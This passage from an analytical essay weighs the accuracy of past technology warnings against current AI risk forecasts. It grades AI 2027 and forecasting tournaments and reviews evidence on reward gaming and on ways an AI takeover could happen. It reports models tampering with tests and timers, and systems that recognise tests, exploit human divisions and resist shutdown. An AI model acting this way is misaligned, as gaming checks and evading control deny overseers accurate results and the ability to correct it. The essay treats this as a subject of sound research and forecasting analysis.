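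A case counted as a false positive only if a government had regulated the risk and later evidence showed, with at least 67 per cent confidence, that the risk did not exist. Four of the 88 cases met this standard. One was the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, which began after twelve soldiers fell ill at a base in New Jersey and one of them died. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the epidemic never came, and the campaign led to some deaths. The other three cases concerned saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and for another third the evidence was still unclear.

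The 88 cases are accusations of overreaction, collected mainly from a few critics' books, and nobody knows how many warnings they were drawn from, so four in 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. The definition also excludes any alarm that governments ignored. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was baseless and frightened many parents, but Hansen and Tickner do not count it because no government restricted the vaccine. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of the precautionary principle, rightly objected to this definition in an article on Cambridge Network.

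Under the same rule, no warning about autonomous weapons could count as a false alarm. No binding treaty restricts these weapons, so even if no army had ever built one, Sharkey's warnings would have been classed as an "unregulated alarm".

A better estimate comes from a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, who started with warnings rather than complaints about them. He checked 31 public controversies about the health risks of technology between 1948 and 1971, which another researcher had listed in the 1970s, against what scientists had learned since. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not, so about 42 per cent were false. The list contains only famous warnings, and the rate for obscure ones could be quite different.

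Mazur also looked for signs that readers could have used at the time to judge a warning. Warnings were more often true if they came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than if they came from officials or campaigners, and if they appeared when few other health scares were in the news. The amount of publicity made no difference, so hype was not a good reason for The Register to be suspicious of Sharkey. The finding about sources is harder to apply, because Sharkey, Sparrow and Altmann were both academics at recognised institutions and campaigners, and most of their forecasts were not based on experiments.

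Eleven of the fifteen warnings about armed robots in the table can be graded on direction, and only one of those failed outright. Mazur found a much higher failure rate, 13 in 31, but he used a harder test. He asked whether the threat to health was real, while a warning about robots can be right about direction even if the harm it predicted remains small.

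## What this implies for judging current warnings about AI risk

Readers cannot yet know whether today's warnings about artificial intelligence are right, just as Sharkey's readers could not know in 2008 whether he was. They can still split each warning into its five parts, check how accurate similar forecasts have been, and write down in advance what would count for or against the warning.

### Three positions from one week

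In November 2026 Paul Christiano opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He meant that AI systems with goals would "call the shots", and that even Donald Trump would be as powerless to stop them as a civilian would be to stop the US military. Christiano helped invent the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers. He heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center, and in September he joined the board of the foundation linked to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT.

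"High" is as vague as "likely", but Christiano has also given numbers. In *Paul Christiano*, a podcast interview by Patel (2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and well above 10 per cent if developers went full speed without precautions. He also saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if nobody slowed down. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) puts his three-year figure at nearly 50 per cent if AI companies take no proactive steps. A steady risk of 10 per cent a year comes to only 27 per cent over three years, so the higher figure must reflect a growing risk, careless companies, or both.

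In a lecture quoted in Gibbs (2026), *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he said an AI system working against a government could recruit human allies and set people with different aims against each other. If officials tried to shut it down, the public might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company had caused the trouble. He added that AI systems can already detect when someone is testing them and change their behaviour.

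The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published its own forecast that week, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. By its definition, AI reaches this level roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The group also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

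The change was sudden. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected the fastest progress, had put even odds on the superhuman researcher arriving before 2029. The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a group that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's August model had given that outcome a probability of less than 4 per cent.

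The estimate is less firm than the forecast built on it. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 if METR includes other companies' models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If AI caused 80 per cent of that smaller speed-up, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.3. Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to the middle of 2028, but most of these rest on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, as was the agreement among authors who all relied on Future Combat Systems.

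Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. Kapoor and Narayanan set out much of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), which compares AI with electricity and the internet. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well find new drugs sooner but clinical trials still take years.

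| | Christiano | AI Futures Project | Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | AI systems take control from people | AI takes over AI research | Society changes more slowly than AI improves |
| Mechanism | Systems pass tests they recognise and exploit human divisions | AI speeds up the research that improves AI | Organisations, rules and professions take time to change |
| Timing | By November 2029 | By the end of 2027 | No date |
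| Scale | Nobody can stop them | Companies prefer AI to the best human researchers | No figure |
| Actor | AI systems far more capable than people | A leading AI company | Employers, professions and governments |
| Would count for it | Superintelligence by November 2027; AI systems that evade control outside tests | Research that goes just as fast without human researchers | Years between what AI can do and what most organisations do with it |
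| Would count against it | Superintelligence in use until November 2029 that people can still switch off | Companies still competing for human researchers at the end of 2027 | Large changes in output or employment within a year or two of a new ability |

Each test is incomplete. If superintelligence has not arrived by November 2029, Christiano's timing will have been wrong, but his mechanism will remain untested. If companies slow down, neither his 50 per cent nor the AI Futures Project's date can be graded, because both assume they won't. A company could also keep its human researchers for reasons unrelated to their usefulness, so somebody would have to measure what they contribute. Kapoor and colleagues gave no date, but November 2031 would be a fair time to check their claim, because it allows five years, the short reading of "soon" used for the robot forecasts.

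The first evidence on their claim is mixed. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) notes that forecasters rightly expected no large effects on national output or employment by now. But adoption, though low, was faster than forecast. AI assisted with 5.7 per cent of work tasks at the end of 2025, whereas most forecasters had expected 4 per cent.

The AI Futures Project and Kapoor and colleagues could both be right, since one forecast is about what happens inside AI companies and the other is about everyone else. Christiano's warning is harder to reconcile with the view that slow institutions are a bottleneck. Hospitals and law firms may take decades to reorganise around AI, but a system trying to seize power would not have to wait for them. The main question is whether it could get what it needed without the cooperation of slow institutions, or by fooling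 the people in them.

### AI forecasts that already have grades

The first deadlines in some AI forecasts have passed. The best known of these forecasts is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (April 2025), a scenario in which AI automates coding and then grows into superintelligence during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, although their middle estimates were somewhat later.

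In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They compared the actual change in each measure with the predicted change and found that progress averaged about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. A later note raised this to 75 per cent as of July 2026. At 65 per cent, the scenario's events of 2027 would take place between late 2027 and the middle of 2029.

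The average includes some large misses. The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of software repairs would rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. The scenario was closer on OpenAI's annual revenue, predicting $18 billion when the actual figure was about $20 billion. By September 2026, according to Todd, Anthropic was earning at a rate of around $65 billion a year, while the scenario had predicted $38 billion for the largest company.

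Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, and the result depends on the method of averaging. Weighting every prediction equally, instead of every category, raises the mean for 2025 from about 65 to 75 per cent and gives a median of 84. They also found an error in a graph in the original forecast. The length of coding task that AI could complete was on schedule by the corrected model, but at only 66 per cent of the pace shown in the original graph. They published the full list of predictions, so anyone who distrusts their grades can redo them. None of the robot forecasters provided anything similar.

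The scenario's timing has been far more accurate than that of the plans for a robot army. But it looked only a few years ahead, and its first deadlines came within months, a period short enough that extending a current trend can give a fairly accurate forecast.

In a larger test, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people in 2022 about threats to humanity. Some were experts in particular fields, and others were "superforecasters", who had done well in earlier forecasting contests. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute checked the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Some of these were about AI, and the table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what happened on four AI benchmarks.

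| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. But both were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity. It cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. An earlier experiment by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt had a similar result for AI, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). AI researchers improved in the experiment's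 second year, but superforecasters still guessed too low.

Across individual participants in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. The results therefore don't support trusting the experts' greater worry about AI in the long run. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely moved either group, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. Being right about how fast AI improves is useful for judging the AI Futures Project's date, but much less useful for judging whether the resulting systems would turn against people.

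### Reward gaming, from 2016 to 2026

One older AI warning is a better test of that question because it concerns a mechanism. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described cases of AI systems gaming their rewards as "likely to become more common as agents and environments increase in complexity". Its six authors included Christiano and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. Engineers often train a system by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores what the system does and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the score is usually an imperfect measure of what the engineers want. A coding model rewarded for passing tests, for example, may learn to tamper with the tests.

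At the time, most examples came from games and simple simulations, but by 2025 METR was finding them in leading commercial models. Some models looked up cached answers or interfered with the timer meant to measure their speed, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of the field. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites METR's report of similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3.

It is less clear how much of this comes from reinforcement learning. The survey compares two related models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The one trained with less reinforcement learning gamed the reward in 0.6 per cent of cases, and the one trained with more did so in 13.9 per cent. The gap is large and in the predicted direction, but it comes from a single family of models, and the survey does not conclude from such comparisons that bigger models cheat more.

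In two experiments, many models did not cheat. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained eight small models with a reward that could be gamed, and only two learned to exploit it. Other models did so within 100 training steps after first being shown examples from a model that cheated. In the worst cases, more than 96 per cent of their final answers gamed the reward. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had five models play text games containing a loophole. Two never used it when playing many games in a row. The other three often needed several games to find it, but once a model had cheated, it almost always cheated again.

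Under the rules used to grade the robot warnings, the direction is borne out, since reward gaming has moved from toy examples to products that millions of people use. The mechanism is also borne out. The claim that complexity makes reward gaming more common is only partly borne out, because no study has separated the effect of complexity from the effect of training methods. The paper gave no date or figure, so its timing and scale can't be graded.

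This success gives some support to Christiano's current warning. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports his worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of for really helping people. But a model that tampers with a test is still a long way from one that overthrows a government. The strongest evidence connecting the two is a 2025 finding, cited in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, that models trained on harmless cheating sometimes, though not always, went on to behave badly in unrelated ways. Christiano thinks better scoring will help for the next few generations of models, but doubts that any single current method has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

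### Which lessons carry over

The robot forecasts suggest, on thin evidence, that a forecast deserves more trust when it rests on a lasting incentive than when it rests on a date. The AI Futures Project's forecast has such an incentive behind it. As long as human researchers are expensive and competitors are close behind, AI companies will want software that can do research. They seem much more likely to keep trying to build it than to succeed in 2027.

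The incentive behind Christiano's warning is less direct, because no company wants to lose control of its own product. Competition gives companies a reason to take risks, but the warning also depends on what training does to a model's goals, a technical question that incentives can't settle. Incentives both support and weaken Kapoor and colleagues' argument, since professions have reason to resist change and employers have reason to hurry it. Human institutions may well set the pace of AI in ordinary times and then change quickly in a crisis, as Ukraine's army did when it adopted drones.

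Forecast dates can be wrong in either direction. The robot army never came, but many recent AI forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Todd had estimated that AI would score 32 per cent on a very hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, and it reached 94 per cent in September. The dates have also moved a lot. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo brought forward his middle estimate for fully automated coding from late 2029 to the middle of 2028, after three months. A forecast of "2027" is probably best read as a guess, since the event could come some months earlier or years later.

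Suspicion of developers' timetables applies less well to AI. Todd found that AI company leaders had been only a little too optimistic, and that a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take 6 to 18 months would have done well. That delay is much smaller than the Army's. However, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marked four of five settled forecasts as missed, including Amodei's that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, and five is a very small sample. Lifland and Kokotajlo's own scenario included a statement similar to Altman's, that AI would work more like an employee in 2025, and they judged it fairly accurate.

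AI companies may be better at meeting dates because they need fewer people's permission. Future Combat Systems needed Congress to fund it for fifteen years, while an AI company can release a model when it is ready. The companies still have an interest in making investors expect rapid progress. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, which would be a good test of its judgement if people agreed on what "powerful" meant. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, tries to make the prediction testable and concludes that it is unlikely to come true.

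Distrust of the claim "it cannot do that" has held up best. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although mathematicians may need several years to validate the result. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. In July 2025, when the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent, and thinks he was far off too.

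This lesson affects all three positions. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected research papers written by AI agents, and conclude that the agents cannot "yet" do open-ended research. That describes the agents of 2026, much as Sharkey described the robots of 2008. Because they say "yet", their conclusion is not a forecast. People who warn about AI risk also rely on an obstacle. Lifland and colleagues write that companies are not on track to align a superhuman researcher, meaning to make it reliably do what people want. They may be right, but researchers could find a better method, perhaps with help from AI systems that are good at research.

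### Where the comparison breaks down

Drones spread slowly enough for people to learn from their mistakes, as Ukrainian engineers did with jamming. Some of those mistakes killed people, but survivors could still correct them. Christiano and the AI Futures Project describe a change in which AI improves AI, perhaps within months, so there may be less time between the first clear sign of trouble and the point where people can no longer correct it.

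A takeover warning would also be very hard to grade afterwards, because anyone who can freely publish a grade in November 2029 will almost certainly find that no takeover happened, whether the risk had been 1 per cent or 50. A list of failed takeover warnings would therefore be poor evidence that such warnings are always wrong. It would not be evidence that they are right either, and people who issue them could easily use this argument to excuse any number of missed dates.

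AI forecasts that give probabilities are easier to score than the vague words of 2008, but a score means little without many forecasts. If somebody thinks the true risk of a takeover in the coming year is equally likely to be 10 per cent or 1 per cent, a year with no takeover should lower the chance they give the higher figure only from 50 to 48 per cent. If the two possible risks were 50 and 5 per cent over three years, three years with no takeover would lower it to about 34 per cent. It makes more sense to grade forecasts of earlier steps, such as Christiano's one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, though one result can't show whether that estimate was right either.

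The people giving the warnings have also changed. In the 2000s, academics raised the alarm while the builders of robots mostly reassured the public. Now Christiano, who sits on the board of a developer's foundation, says that the industry, "including OpenAI", is not on track to make the risk acceptable (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). There is some reason to take him seriously, because he has seen the technology from the inside and is criticising an organisation he helps to govern. But that does not prove him right, and warning that a product could overthrow governments also advertises the product's power.

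Developers also hold most of the evidence. Ukrainian technicians could open a crashed Molniya and see that it had no antenna, but nobody outside an AI company can inspect an unreleased model that way. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's data, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on trust. In it, METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

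### Acting on a small chance

A forecast can be unlikely to come true and still be a good reason to act. The usual test multiplies the probability of the harm, p, by the loss that acting would avoid, L, and compares the result with the cost of acting, C:

act if p × L > C

Suppose that in 2010 an airport had faced a 5 per cent chance of a drone attack that would do £1 billion of damage, and that detectors costing £20 million would prevent half of it. The detectors would reduce the expected loss by £25 million (5 per cent of £500 million), so they would be worth buying, as they would be at any probability above 4 per cent. Yet there would be a 95 per cent chance that no attack came and the warning looked like a false alarm. The share of warnings that prove false, about 42 per cent in Mazur's list, is therefore not enough by itself to decide whether to heed the next one.

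Nobody has the numbers needed to do the same calculation for an AI takeover. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms now. Purely for illustration, the table assumes that a one-year pause would remove a tenth of the takeover risk but cause 2 million deaths by delaying new medicines. It shows how many lives the pause would be expected to save.

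| Chance of a takeover | If a takeover kills 1 billion people | If it kills 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 million | 80 million |
| 1% | 1 million | 8 million |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 800,000 |

With a billion deaths, the pause is worthwhile at Christiano's 10 per cent but not at his 1 per cent, and with eight billion it is worthwhile at either. But the result depends as much on whether the pause works as on which of his figures is right. If the pause removed only a hundredth of the risk, every figure in the table would fall by nine-tenths. If it let a less careful competitor get ahead, it could add to the risk. Christiano's argument for stopping now is partly about competition, since he thinks that China could otherwise steal a superintelligent system and leave American companies unable to slow down later.

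*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) attempts a more serious version of this calculation for science as a whole, weighing the benefits of research against the dangers of new technology with forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Superforecasters and experts disagreed substantially about those dangers, so p depends on whose forecasts are used.

Critics object that the test can justify any alarm. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, and someone who wants a larger number can always describe a worse disaster. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an enormous reward or punishment that you can't rule out.

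The objection is strongest where nobody can check the probability. Suppose there are 100 warnings, each with a true chance of 1 per cent and the same costs and losses as at the airport. Acting on all of them would cost £2 billion and save an expected £500 million, so the test correctly rejects them. If the people giving the warnings all put the chance at 5 per cent, the test accepts every one. The formula works as intended in both cases, and the exaggerated probability causes the damage. The record of past attacks would eventually expose the exaggeration for airports, but there are no past cases of a takeover, and the tournament gives no reason to think that good short-term forecasters can estimate that probability.

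Someone who warns of a disaster can still give reasons for the probability they assign to it. Christiano's warning is supported by ten years of evidence on reward gaming, not just a description of a terrible outcome, even if that evidence can't establish whether the probability is 10 per cent or 1 per cent. The test should also include the harm that acting on a warning might do, and rival warnings about that harm, since a disaster that follows from a pause is just as easy to imagine.

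When the probability is this uncertain, measures that cost little or have other uses are much easier to defend than a pause. Christiano wants companies to protect their models and research secrets from theft before they improve their algorithms any further. Better security would be worth paying for even if no AI system ever tried to take over, because it also protects against theft by people.
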